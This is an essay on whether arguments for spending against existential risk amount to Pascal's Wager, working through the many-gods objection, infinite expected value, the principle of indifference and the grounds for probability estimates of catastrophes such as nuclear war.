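# Is the existential risk argument a form of Pascal's Wager? The reply that technological risks can be estimated

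## The comparison with Pascal's Wager and the reply to it

Pascal's Wager is the argument that a person should bet on the existence of God because the possible reward is infinite, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs anything the person could lose by betting. The existential risk argument is that human extinction would be so bad that even a small chance of preventing it justifies large public spending. In 2015 the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe compared the two and argued that anyone persuaded by the case for fighting extinction should be equally persuaded by the case for betting on God. One reply is that people can reasonably estimate the probability of a technological catastrophe, such as nuclear war, but have no way of choosing among endless competing religious hypotheses.

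Both arguments rely on two concepts from decision theory, credence and expected value. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is less likely than not. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with one chance in a hundred of paying £500 has an expected value of £5, so a buyer who goes by expected value will pay £3 for it but not £8.

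### Pascal's Wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal set out his argument in three or four pages of his *Pensées*, as the philosophers Hájek and Jackson point out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, those pages apparently contain four arguments, and only the third is traditionally called Pascal's Wager.

Pascal builds up to an infinite prize in stages. He starts with even odds, as in a coin toss, and a stake of the bettor's one earthly life. If the prize were two lives, the expected value in modern terms would be ½ × 2 = 1, which only matches the stake, and Pascal allows that one might still bet. If the prize were three lives, the expected value would be 1.5, and refusing would be imprudent. But the prize in the wager is an eternity of happy life, so one winning chance against any finite number of losing ones is enough to justify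 betting.

In the table below, p is the bettor's credence that God exists, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are ordinary finite values.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | ∞ | f₁ | p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞ |
| Bet against God | f₂ | f₃ | p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite |

The value f₁ represents a life in which the bettor gives up Sundays and some pleasures for nothing, and f₃ represents the same life without the sacrifice. Some versions put eternal damnation in the bottom left cell. This makes the expected value of betting against God minus infinity, and the case for betting on God remains at least as strong.

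Half of infinity is infinite, and so is a billionth of it, so the size of p doesn't matter as long as p is above zero. Pascal therefore needs no evidence for God beyond whatever it takes to keep the credence positive, though he does need there to be a credence. Hájek and Jackson treat zero, infinitesimal, extremely low, imprecise and undefined probabilities separately because each raises a different problem for the Wager. These distinctions will matter below, since people who call a probability "unknown" may mean that it is small, imprecise or undefined.

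### The existential risk argument

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. This usually follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, quoted on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, which covers both the premature end of Earth-originating intelligent life and the lasting, drastic destruction of its prospects. A war that killed half the world's population and left the rest to rebuild would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe, whereas a collapse from which the survivors' descendants never recovered would count as one. The enormous value at stake comes mostly from people who do not exist yet, because such a catastrophe takes away everyone who would have lived afterwards as well as the people it kills.

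Write V for the value of the future that the catastrophe would destroy, p for the probability of the catastrophe, r for the fraction of that probability that a programme of spending would remove, and c for the value of the best other use of the money. By expected value, the spending is worth it when

p × r × V > c.

Since V is so large, the inequality can hold even when p × r is very small. Bostrom argues that, with at least 10¹⁶ future people at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point matters at least a hundred times more than the lives of a million people now living. A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ is 10⁸, or a hundred million lives. Emil Karlsson repeats these numbers in order to ridicule them in Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom*.

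V is huge here but finite, so if p × r is low enough, c outweighs the expected benefit. An estimate of the probability can therefore change the decision, unlike in the simple Wager, where a bettor should make the same choice whether the chance of God's existence is 0.4 or 0.0004. The inequality also contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Somebody might have a good estimate of how likely a nuclear war is but no idea whether a particular disarmament programme would make one less likely.

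### Munthe's challenge

Munthe, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, published the comparison on his blog on 1 February 2015, under the title "Why Aren't Existential Risk / Ultimate Harm Argument Advocates All Attending Mass?" In Philosophical Comment's *New paper on precaution and existential risk online for free reading* (2016), he called it slightly tongue-in-cheek, but the complaint behind it is serious. He wrote that threats to humanity are not new, and neither is the idea that ordinary moral theories give people reasons to avert them. The only distinctive idea he found in the newer literature was that the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies substantial sacrifices, regardless of what else the resources could do. A mere possibility here means a scenario that nobody has ruled out but that no specific evidence supports.

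His reconstruction of the reasoning on Philosophical Comment has five steps, with research into moving humanity off the Earth as the example:

1. Technology T might possibly prevent or mitigate existential risk E.
2. It would be extremely bad if E came about.
3. So if E were otherwise going to happen, preventing it would be extremely good.
4. So if E were otherwise going to happen, having a workable T would be extremely good.
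5. So there are good reasons to spend substantial resources on investigating T and, perhaps, on making it work.

Munthe has doubts about step 2. He thinks that whether the end of the species is bad depends on where the value of human existence comes from, how the end comes (it need not involve carnage), and what comes afterwards. But the comparison with Pascal rests on a later flaw, in the move from steps 3 and 4 to step 5. Steps 3 and 4 concern how good prevention would be if E were on its way. Step 5 drops that condition, though no earlier step gives the probability that E is on its way or that T would work. By the same reasoning, a homeowner could remortgage to pay for a meteorite-proof roof because it would be very valuable if a meteorite were about to hit the house.

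A defender can fairly answer that no careful advocate argues like this, because the expected-value version includes p and r, which the schema leaves out. But the defender then has to give values for both and some basis for them.

Munthe then lists faults that he thinks the arguments share. Both face innumerable rival scenarios, and both leave out what the bettor gives up, such as Sundays or money that could have gone to relieving global poverty. But he says he will not attack the existential risk argument on these grounds. His challenge on Philosophical Comment is that anyone impressed by the existential risk argument should be equally impressed by Pascal's Wager. Pascal held that a person can gradually acquire real belief by practising the rituals, so to be consistent, the advocates should spend their Sundays at mass, or at whatever service the god they bet on demands. Munthe very much doubts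 that they do.

People faced with Munthe's challenge can accept Pascal's Wager, give up their own argument, find a relevant difference between the two, or deny that they ever relied on the argument he describes. The philosopher Karim Jebari gave a reply close to the last of these on his own blog within days. According to Munthe's summary, in an addendum of 6 February on Philosophical Comment, Jebari drew on the work of Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, to show that one can take such risks seriously without relying on the simple argument, and so escape the comparison at least in part. Munthe agreed, but added that the conclusion then no longer looks obvious, because someone who reasons in this more developed way has to weigh the threat against other things and may find that large spending is unjustified.

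### Häggström's answer and Karlsson's objections

The posts also led to an invitation for Munthe to debate Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. In *Here be dragons*, Häggström (2016) warned that technological progress carries enormous risks, including human extinction, along with its benefits, and called for mapping the dangers in advance. Section 10.4 of the book deals with the comparison to Pascal, which Häggström rejects in the section's title, according to Debunking Denialism.

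*The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe 2019) counts Häggström's reply as the one published response to Munthe's posts and finds three defences in it. First, Häggström raised the many-gods objection, which says that there are so many incompatible teachings about how to escape damnation that the Wager supports none of them. Second, he argued that the likelihoods in the existential risk scenarios are better supported by evidence than those of the various Abrahamic teachings, which have too little. Third, he said that he and, he believed, other advocates were modest and wanted only some moderate investigation of the dangers. Munthe rejects all three defences and turns the many-gods objection around, arguing that there are as many imaginable catastrophes as imaginable gods.

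The plea of modesty does little to separate the two arguments, because a defender of Pascal's Wager could also ask for a modest commitment, such as attending mass once a month. Häggström may not hold to it consistently either. Reviewing his work in the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, Bergström (2016) found that Häggström seems to accept putting nearly all available resources into making extinction less likely, but also resists that conclusion. Häggström does not always follow expected value, and he refuses to let it justify destroying Germany to stop a one-in-a-million doomsday plot. But that refusal only limits what one may do about a risk and does not settle how to estimate its probability.

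Munthe and Karlsson give different accounts of what Häggström said about the probability. In the version on Debunking Denialism, his final defence is that an existential risk need not have a low probability just because its probability is unknown. Saying that the probability is unknown more or less concedes that there is no estimate of it, which is close to the opposite of saying that good evidence supports the likelihoods.

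Both accounts come from opponents. Häggström (2021) gives his own account in a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, and he makes a different claim. He is wary of calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero", because readers tend to take that to mean "very small". He denies "making Pascal's Wager-type arguments" and puts his own credence in an existential catastrophe from AI within the next hundred years at about 10%, the figure the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2020.

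People use the reply that technological risks can be estimated to make at least three different claims: that the probability of extinction has decent evidence behind it, that it is unknown and therefore might not be low, and that it is rather high. The quality of the evidence doesn't depend on how high the probability is, since an insurer's figure of one in a million can rest on excellent records and a figure of 10% can be a hunch. Only the claim about evidence supports the view that extinction risk differs from the existence of gods because its probability can be estimated.

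Karlsson thinks that none of this helps. His review, dated 2 October 2016, is openly hostile, and Debunking Denialism is not a place where he minces words, but the objections are distinct and deserve a sentence each:

- Anyone who postulates a bad enough outcome can override all the evidence that the outcome is unlikely, and could justify blowing up a statue in case it turns into a demon.
- Counting the people who would otherwise never be born would make abortion or the use of a condom worse than genocide.
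- Multiplying probabilities by values may work for everyday choices, but nobody has validated the method at such extremes.
- The many-gods objection hits both arguments, because people can invent as many doomsday scenarios as they like.
- Two arguments can belong to the same general type even if an objection works against only one of them.
- Pascal treated the probability of God as unknown more than as low, so the remark that an unknown probability may not be low fails to set Häggström apart from him.

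The objection about types is weaker than it looks. Karlsson wants to conclude that anyone who rejects the Wager must also reject the existential risk argument, but this follows only if both arguments have the fault that defeats the Wager. They could resemble each other without sharing that fault, so nobody needs to deny the resemblance.

Karlsson's point about Pascal is much better. He quotes the passage in which Pascal writes that "Reason can decide nothing here" and compares the question of God's existence to a coin toss. An advocate who says only that the probability of extinction is unknown is treating extinction just as Pascal treated God's existence. To avoid this, the advocate needs to give an estimate and reasons for it.

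### The reply in premises

The reply worth examining is therefore the one that does not rely on ignorance. This estimability reply combines the many-gods objection with the claim about evidence. It holds that we can reasonably estimate the probabilities of technological risks but not those of rival religious hypotheses, so the existential risk argument differs from Pascal's Wager in the respect that matters. The point about rival gods is fairly common outside academic philosophy. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two major flaws in the Wager, the first being that many religions promise eternal bliss to believers and eternal punishment to everyone else. Nuclear war illustrates the point about evidence. The weapons exist and people can study a history of crises, but no similar evidence helps anyone decide between a god who rewards faith and a god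 who rewards honest doubt.

Written out, the reply runs as follows.

1. Pascal's Wager fails because nothing favours one god over its rivals.
2. Technological risks, such as the risk of nuclear war, admit reasonable probability estimates.
3. This difference removes from the existential risk argument the flaw that undoes the Wager.
4. So the existential risk argument does not fall with the Wager.

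The conclusion is narrow enough that a person can accept it and still think large spending against extinction is a mistake, perhaps because of what Karlsson says about expected value at the extremes. Premise 1 also commits the defender to the view that the Wager fails because of rival gods. On Debunking Denialism, Karlsson also objects that the Wager assumes that God's existence has a probability above zero and that God will respect a belief adopted out of self-interest. If one of those assumptions is the real problem, rival gods may have little to do with the Wager's failure.

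Whether premise 2 holds depends on what "risks" means. Munthe uses "existential risk" for cases where decision-makers know only that something terrible is possible or vaguely likely. He contrasts this with risk in the technical sense, which combines a precise probability with a precise value. On his usage, premise 2 is hard to defend almost by definition when the technological risk is existential. Bostrom's definition does not mention probabilities, so on his usage each risk has to be checked for a reasonable estimate. Even then, the estimate would supply only p. Munthe objected that both the catastrophe and the remedy are merely possible, and r cannot be derived from a sound estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

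## Why rival gods undo the Wager, and whether equal probability is the reason

The usual table for Pascal's Wager has a single column for God. According to the many-gods objection, it needs more columns because other gods could offer the same reward to different people. According to the first premise of the estimability reply, these extra columns ruin the Wager because nothing favours one god over its rivals. That explanation is wrong for the Wager with an infinite prize, but roughly right for later versions by Pascal's defenders.

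### From the imam to the god who rewards doubt

The eighteenth-century French philosopher Denis Diderot objected, in a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." If an infinite reward for Catholics is a reason to become Catholic, an infinite reward for Muslims is just as good a reason to become Muslim. J. L. Mackie later extended the objection to the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile pointed out that anyone can easily invent more gods by imagining, for each real number x, a god who would rather contemplate x than do anything else.

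These rivals make it harder to choose a religion, but they don't yet give anyone a reason to choose none. If every god on the list saves believers of some kind, any religion is a better bet than no religion. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers adding a generous god who saves everybody, and thinks the Wager's defender has a plausible answer. A believer wins if either the generous god or the believer's own exclusive god exists, whereas a non-believer wins only if the generous god exists.

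So the non-believer needs a god who saves only non-believers. Duncan recounts that David Hume suggested in his dialogues on religion that a god offended by human folly would spare only the philosophical sceptics, and that the Victorian critic Leslie Stephen seems to have been the first to use the idea against Pascal. Michael Martin proposed a god who punishes the people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. The reward need not come from a god. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggest supreme pleasure machines that deliver infinite utility whatever a person believes.

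In *Thoughts on Religion*, Diderot comes close to describing the god of the sceptics when he counts humble doubt as a good work. But he also writes that the author of nature will neither reward him for having been intelligent nor damn him for having been a fool. Such a god treats believers and doubters alike, so nobody has a reason to bet either way.

### With a finite reward

Suppose first that salvation has an enormous but finite value V. God A saves only A's worshippers, god B saves only B's, and god S saves only people who worship neither. The bettor's credences in the three are p, q and s. Ignoring small losses such as time spent worshipping, the bets look like this.

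| | A exists (p) | B exists (q) | S exists (s) | No god exists | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship A | V | 0 | 0 | 0 | pV |
| Worship B | 0 | V | 0 | 0 | qV |
| Worship neither | 0 | 0 | V | 0 | sV |

The expected gain from worshipping A rather than B is (p − q)V. If p equals q, this is zero however large V is. If p is 0.02, q is 0.01 and V is a million units, the expected gain from choosing A is 10,000 units, so the choice between the gods is easy even though both credences are low.

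Equal credences in A and B are not a reason to worship neither, though. If p and q are both 0.02 and s is zero, worshipping either god is worth 0.02V and worshipping neither is worth nothing. Someone who worshipped neither because A and B were equally likely would be like someone who is offered a free choice between two equally good lottery tickets and takes neither. The case for worshipping neither depends on (p − s)V, which compares a god with its opposite. The fact that many religions promise eternal bliss only shows that p and q are close, which lets the bettor choose either god but doesn't justify worshipping neither.

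Duncan puts the ordinary costs back in. Let H be a finite stand-in for the value of heaven and f the expected worldly cost of belief. Then Christian belief beats non-belief exactly when

p − s > f/H.

Since H can be arbitrarily large, f/H can be arbitrarily close to zero, so in practice the bettor only has to know which of p and s is bigger. Duncan notes that credences of 0.00002 and 0.00001 would be enough to make Christian belief incomparably better.

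This matters for the estimability reply because people tend to say only that rival gods are *about* equally likely. At these stakes, approximate equality is not enough. If V is 10¹⁶ and the credences differ by one billionth, the expected values differ by ten million units. The critic has to claim either that the credences are exactly equal or that nobody can tell which is larger.

### With an infinite reward

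If the reward is infinite, as Pascal supposed, 0.02 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞ are both infinite. The bettor can't subtract one from the other, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. Worshipping any god with a positive probability has infinite expected value, and if s is above zero, so does worshipping none.

Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the many-gods objection, and it works even when the probabilities are unequal. Someone with superb evidence for Catholicism might have a credence of 0.99 in the Catholic God and one in a billion in the god of the sceptics. Going to mass and staying at home would still have the same expected value. So the infinite Wager fails when there are rival gods, whether or not anyone has evidence about them, and the first premise of the estimability reply is wrong about why it fails.

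It breaks down with only one god, too. Alan Hájek, developing a point of Antony Duff's, asks what happens if a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Writing f for the finite value of not wagering, the expected value of the toss is

½ × ∞ + ½ × f = ∞,

the same as that of wagering outright. Wagering only if one's ticket wins a million-ticket lottery does just as well. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, go through both calculations, and the same reasoning covers much less pious plans. A person who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger has some chance of ending up a believer anyway, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite. A person who works hard at avoiding belief might fail. On Pascal's assumptions, then, almost anything a person does is as good as wagering for God, and this is Hájek's objection from mixed strategies.

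Bradley Monton replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a coin-tosser who gets tails is back where she started and has the same reason to toss again. With probability 1, the coin eventually lands heads and she goes to mass. Steven Robertson answered with a gambler who rolls a die with 4 sides, then 9, then 16, and so on, and goes to mass only if a particular face comes up. Her chance of missing every time is ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches ½ rather than 0. Kenny Easwaran and Monton then imagined uncountably many rolls, which bring the probability of going to mass back to 1, though they concede that nobody could carry them out. This exchange concerns where a persistent gambler ends up. Hájek's complaint was that tossing the coin has the same expected value as going straight to mass, and that is still true at the first toss.

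Bostrom's argument does not have this defect, because the 10¹⁶ future people in his calculation are a finite number, and half of them are fewer than all of them. A defender of the existential risk argument could offer this as a reply, but it concerns the size of the prize, not whether anyone can estimate the probabilities, and it loses its force once somebody repairs the Wager.

### Rules that make probability count again

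Most people feel that the tie is absurd. Duncan illustrates this with two lottery tickets. An urn holds a million marbles, one white and the rest black. The first ticket wins if a black marble is drawn, and the second wins only if the white one is. Everybody prefers the first ticket when the prize is a million dollars, and raising the prize to infinite happiness hardly seems a reason to become indifferent.

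George Schlesinger proposed a rule to fit this intuition: when several options all have infinite expected value, choose the one most likely to deliver the prize. A bettor who follows it takes the first ticket, wagers outright rather than tossing a coin, and worships the likeliest of several jealous gods. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, finds the rule plausible but thinks it looks ad hoc. Decision theorists normally derive the expected value rule from axioms about preference. One axiom says that, with the prizes fixed, a person should prefer the better chance of the better prize, and infinite values violate it. Schlesinger in effect simply reinstates that axiom without saying what happens to the rest of the system.

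Bartha's own repair is to stop giving each outcome a value and to work with ratios. The value of A relative to B, measured from a base point Z, is

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z)).

We can measure value on a scale where salvation (B) scores 1 and an ordinary life (Z) scores 0. Any finite good then also scores 0, because its distance from an ordinary life is negligible compared with the infinite distance between an ordinary life and salvation. A 0.02 chance of salvation scores 0.02, a 0.01 chance scores 0.01, and letting a coin toss decide whether to wager halves the score. Worldly pleasures still count for nothing, as Pascal wanted, but the probability of salvation again affects how much a choice is worth.

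In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy doubts that this rescues Pascal's conclusion. He argues that betting on a "jealous cartel" is no worse than betting on the single jealous god that Bartha's analysis favours, and that anyone who accepts infinite utilities has no good reason to rule out infinitely small credences.

The simplest repair is to make the reward finite. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal has a finite number of possible readers, so there is a lowest credence among those whose credence in God is positive. A finite reward large enough to persuade a reader with that credence will persuade all the others with positive credence. This repair loses very little as decision theory, but it does lose some of Pascal's theology, since he thought nothing could be better than salvation, and any finite reward could be larger.

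All these repairs bring back the (p − s) comparison. Under Schlesinger's rule, Bartha's ratios or a large finite prize, a person should worship A only if A is more likely than the god who rewards the opposite. Evidence about gods therefore becomes relevant for the first time, and so does the claim that no such evidence exists.

### Why endlessly many gods cannot all be equally likely

People who say that rival gods are equally likely usually rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence gives no reason to favour one over another. The rule works well for dice, because their faces are made to be alike, but it can give strange answers elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a lottery ticket either wins or loses, but nobody should conclude from this that its chance of winning is one half.

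Assigning equal probabilities gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are listed. If they are "God" and "no god", each gets ½. If they are a Catholic god, a Sunni god and no god, each gets ⅓, so the probability of atheism falls from ½ to ⅓ without any new evidence. Splitting the Christian god into one who favours Catholics and one who favours Baptists would change the numbers again.

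With an infinite list, the principle gives no usable answer. Suppose there are infinitely many possible gods, no two of whom can both exist, and each has the same positive credence ε. For any whole number n larger than 1/ε, the probability that one of the first n gods exists would be n × ε, which is impossible because it is more than 1. If ε is one in a million, the probabilities of the first 1,000,001 gods already add up to more than 1.

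The equal credence would therefore have to be zero. But standard probability theory includes a rule called countable additivity. If hypotheses exclude one another and can be numbered first, second, third and so on, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. Zeros add up to zero, even if there are infinitely many. So a person who gives each god on the list a credence of zero must also give zero to the claim that any of them exists. This is consistent, but it doesn't represent the view of an agnostic who thinks one of these gods may exist and has no idea which.

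Cargile's gods differ slightly because there are too many real numbers to put in a numbered list. If x had to lie between 0 and 1, a person could spread credence evenly over the whole interval and give each individual god zero. Similarly, physicists give a radium atom zero probability of decaying at exactly noon, although it might. But if x can be any real number, the earlier difficulty returns, because the stretches from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on would all need the same probability, and they can be put in a numbered list.

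There are ways out, and each has a price:

- A person can drop countable additivity and add up probabilities only for finitely many hypotheses at a time. Each god then gets zero while "some god on the list" gets, say, 0.3. On the usual convention that zero times infinity is zero, no individual god is then worth a bet. It is also an odd state of mind, since the person thinks there may well be a god on the list but gives zero probability to finding it among the first trillion.
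- Each god can get the same infinitesimal credence, a number above zero but below every positive real number. Hájek and Jackson report that Sylvia Wenmackers considers whether the infinite range of possible deities could justify such a credence in Pascal's God. Whether it defeats the Wager depends on which infinity stands for salvation. If the credence is the reciprocal of that value, their product is 1, and a free Sunday might be worth more.
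- The gods can get unequal weights, such as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1. This needs no exotic mathematics, but someone has to decide which god goes first. William Lycan and Schlesinger would put a perfect being there because it is the simplest hypothesis, and Jeff Jordan would mark down gods with no tradition behind them.

So nobody can hold, within ordinary probability theory, that there are infinitely many possible gods, all equally likely, and that one of them may well exist. The popular form of the estimability reply comes close to asserting this. Its defenders can rely on a much weaker assumption, because the finite calculation only required a god and its opposite to be equally likely.

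Infinitely many gods can cancel completely even if some are far likelier than others. Suppose each god is paired with an opposite who saves exactly the people the first god would not. Each member of the first pair has probability ⅛, each member of the second 1/16, each member of the third 1/32, and so on. The gods' probabilities add up to ½, which leaves ½ for atheism, so no rule of probability is broken. With a finite reward V, worshipping any one of the gods, or none, is worth V/4.

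### Whether anything favours a god over its opposite

Duncan defends what he calls a modest many-gods objection, which says only that people cannot tell whether the Christian god who saves Christians is more likely than the god who saves sceptics. The objection therefore doesn't require anyone to think that the gods in such a pair are equally likely.

Duncan grants that scripture is some evidence for the first god and that the second has no scripture at all. He thinks this evidence is extremely weak, because the gospels were written decades after the events by people who were not eyewitnesses, and other religions also report miracles. He also makes a moral argument against both gods. Withholding salvation from people because of an innocent belief is arbitrary, even if salvation is a gift that nobody deserves, just as it is arbitrary for a teacher to give Halloween sweets to every child except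 the one with red hair. Duncan concludes that a morally perfect being would not do this. Because his argument might be mistaken, he gives each god a probability of a small fraction of 1% rather than zero.

The moral argument counts a little less against the god of the sceptics. Pascal's bettor, by assumption, lacks sufficient evidence for God. A god who hides the evidence and then rewards people for not believing without it at least rewards an intellectual virtue, unlike a god who hides the evidence and then demands belief. So scripture slightly favours the god who demands belief, while morality slightly favours the god of the sceptics. Duncan does not believe that people can weigh the two finely enough to detect a difference of, for example, 0.001%, and he concludes that the Wager gives no reason to prefer either god.

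This is a better argument than the principle of indifference, since it does not depend on anybody's list. A reader who thinks more highly of the gospels will not accept it, and Duncan admits that he is asking such readers to grant his assessment for the sake of argument. A second difficulty is that someone who still leans very slightly towards the Christian god has a small difference in credence to multiply by a vast V. Duncan has to say that so slight a lean is too unreliable to act on. That seems sensible, but the principle applies to tiny differences and huge stakes in general, so a critic could use it against catastrophes as readily as against gods.

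Duncan's argument also fits poorly with the estimability reply because he collects quite a lot of evidence about gods, argues about how strong it is, and puts an upper limit on two of the probabilities.

### Franklin and the gods nobody believes in

Pascal's defenders also have a blunter reply, which is to leave the exotic gods out. Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians around 1660, for whom the serious options were Catholicism and atheism. Franklin's *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* argues that any real decision starts from a short list of options that the person takes seriously. There might be an elephant in the next room, but nobody acts on that possibility, because there is no evidence for it. Criminal courts work in the same way. Lord Denning held that a jury can still convict if it can dismiss a remote possibility of innocence as "possible but not in the least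 probable".

Franklin's main example comes from nuclear power, where safety engineers have to decide which risks to a plant justify spending money on precautions. Nobody on a risk committee raises a "many catastrophes objection", arguing that no precaution is worthwhile because people can imagine endless other accidents. The engineers deal with the risks that, as far as they know, have a real chance of happening. Franklin thinks a person choosing a religion should do the same. The person's probabilities will be subjective, but they must rest on the available evidence, and gods that philosophers made up to win an argument get a probability of zero.

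Franklin thus uses nuclear technology, which defenders of the estimability reply like to contrast with religion, as a model for how to think about religion. He illustrates the result with probabilities for a modern educated Westerner: 0.7 for materialist atheism, 0.1 for the religion of the person's parents, 0.1 for "amorphous spirituality", 0.01 for the Hindu school Advaita Vedanta and 0.005 for Mormonism. He replaces Pascal's infinite payoff with a finite one that he calls HUGE, and in his example he assigns it to the parents' religion and Mormonism. Multiplying probability by payoff makes the parents' religion twenty times as good a bet as Mormonism. Because the evidence is thin and more of it could easily change the numbers, Franklin recommends a serious investigation of religion rather than immediate conversion.

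This defence is hard to accept as it stands. Paul Saka, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Pascal's contemporaries knew about Judaism, Islam, ancient paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined more. Franklin himself says that Pascal did not state the options fairly. The Jesuits, whom Pascal had attacked in print, held that good works might save a person who wagered against God, so at least one rival view was a real doctrine of the time rather than one invented as a counterexample.

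Franklin's zero probabilities are also a problem. He allows that an invented god could acquire a positive probability if someone found a halfway reasonable argument for it. But under the standard rule for revising credences, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. His zeros make more sense as a decision to ignore a hypothesis for the time being. The god of the sceptics probably qualifies for a positive probability by Franklin's standard, since Duncan's point about intellectual virtue is at least a halfway reasonable argument for it. If so, the bettor has to compare p with s after all.

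Still, the core of Franklin's case survives these objections. Someone who admits the god of the sceptics as a possibility need not think it as likely as the god of a major religion. Cargile's number-loving gods have no arguments for them, no scripture and no adherents, and treating them as equally probable as the god of Islam looks more like a debating move than a judgement about evidence. If people can rank religious hypotheses even this roughly, the estimability reply cannot rest on the claim that probabilities can be estimated for technological risks but not for gods.

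Its defender would have to say that the technological estimates are better, and Franklin's example could support this. He says the initial numbers depend on the evidence the person happens to have grown up with. A Mormon's daughter with the same education might swap the 0.1 and the 0.005, and a figure that depends on the family someone was born into is a poor guide to whether a god exists. But to use this against the Wager, the defender needs a standard for a reasonable estimate and has to apply it to the figures for nuclear war too.

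## What makes a probability estimate reasonable

A defender of the estimability reply needs estimates for nuclear war that depend less on a person's upbringing than Franklin's figures for religions do. People who call an estimate reasonable usually mean one of four things:

- The number comes from observed frequencies. An insurer with ten years of records on a million houses can count how many burned down.
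- The number follows from a model that has passed tests. An engineer can work out the chance that a new bridge will fail in a storm from equations that worked for earlier bridges.
- The number comes from someone with a checked record. If it rained on about 70% of the days when a forecaster gave rain a 70% chance, her 70% for tomorrow deserves some trust.
- The number is coherent, meaning that it fits the person's other credences under the rules of probability. A gambler whose chances for the horses in a race add up to 100% passes this test even if he has never seen a horse.

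Frequencies, tested models and track records all connect a probability estimate to evidence beyond the estimator's own beliefs. Coherence requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other, so it is a much weaker test, though it does catch some mistakes.

### What coherence rules out

Some people hold that nobody can give a meaningful probability for an unprecedented event such as a total nuclear war, and that its probability over the next century is therefore 50/50. The economist Alex Tabarrok heard this from many readers when he blogged about the likelihood of nuclear war. In *Wiblin, Probability, and Nuclear War*, Rob Wiblin suggests asking such people for the probability of a total nuclear war in the next 100 years, the probability of one between 2121 and 2221, and the probability of at least one in the next 200 years. They have to answer 50/50 each time, and Wiblin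 says that these answers contradict each other.

Strictly speaking, they only come very close. Let A be a war in the first century and B a war in the second. Then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = ½ + ½ − P(A and B).

This can equal ½ only if P(A and B) is also ½, which would mean that war is certain to happen in both centuries or in neither. Nobody believes that. If the two centuries were independent, the answer to the last question would be ¾. The answers contradict each other outright if the questions are changed slightly, to how likely it is that the *first* total nuclear war will come in this century, in the next one, or in the one after that. Each of these would be unprecedented, so each gets a probability of ½, but at most one of them can happen, and the three probabilities add up to 150%.

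So "unprecedented, therefore 50/50" is a bad rule, but Wiblin's questions don't supply a better number. Someone who treats the centuries as independent can answer 1%, 1% and 1.99%, or 40%, 40% and 64%, and be coherent either way. Someone who refuses to give a number can't be shown to be inconsistent. Tabarrok's readers went wrong only when they turned "no meaningful probability" into 50%.

On one reading, Pascal did the same. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, reports that Edward McClennen finds a version of the Wager addressed to a person in radical uncertainty. That person is supposed to give the alternatives equal probabilities and then calculate the expected value.

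Religious credences can be coherent too. Franklin's illustrative figures for five worldviews add up to 0.915, which leaves 0.085 for everything else. If coherence were enough to make an estimate reasonable, people could reasonably estimate the probabilities of gods, and the estimability reply would no longer distinguish technological risks from gods.

### Small, unknown and arbitrary

A probability can be small and still rest on good evidence. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, give the example of a one in ten million annual chance of an asteroid impact big enough to cause extinction. Astronomers can check this estimate by studying craters and tracking asteroids.

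An unknown probability need not be small. Suppose somebody has bent a coin without saying which way. A person who has never seen it tossed doesn't know whether its chance of landing heads is 0.2 or 0.8, but a few hundred tosses would give a good estimate.

A probability is arbitrary when no evidence constrains it. One person might put the probability that Cargile's god of the number 7 exists at one in a thousand and another at one in a trillion, and neither could offer evidence for their number. An arbitrary probability can also be large, like the 50% that Tabarrok's readers gave for nuclear war.

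Arguments about whether a worry is "Pascalian" often go wrong because advocates take the word to mean that the probability is tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working in AI safety, when asked how likely human extinction was in the next decade, gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%, but never one in a sextillion. The post concludes that a 10% chance is a normal probability, the kind people reason about all the time. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who work on a risk they put at one in a thousand are not falling for Pascal's Wager either.

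Both posts are right about the size of the probability. But many sceptics who say "Pascalian" mean that the numbers have no grounding, a complaint that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make about forecasts of AI catastrophe. These sceptics would object to an ungrounded 10% as much as to an ungrounded one in a sextillion, and perhaps more, since people are likelier to act on the 10%. They want to know where the probability came from, so telling them that it is high doesn't help. The discussion then tends to deteriorate, with one side listing eminent scientists who share the worry and the other questioning the scientists' motives.

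### Risk, uncertainty and the weight of evidence

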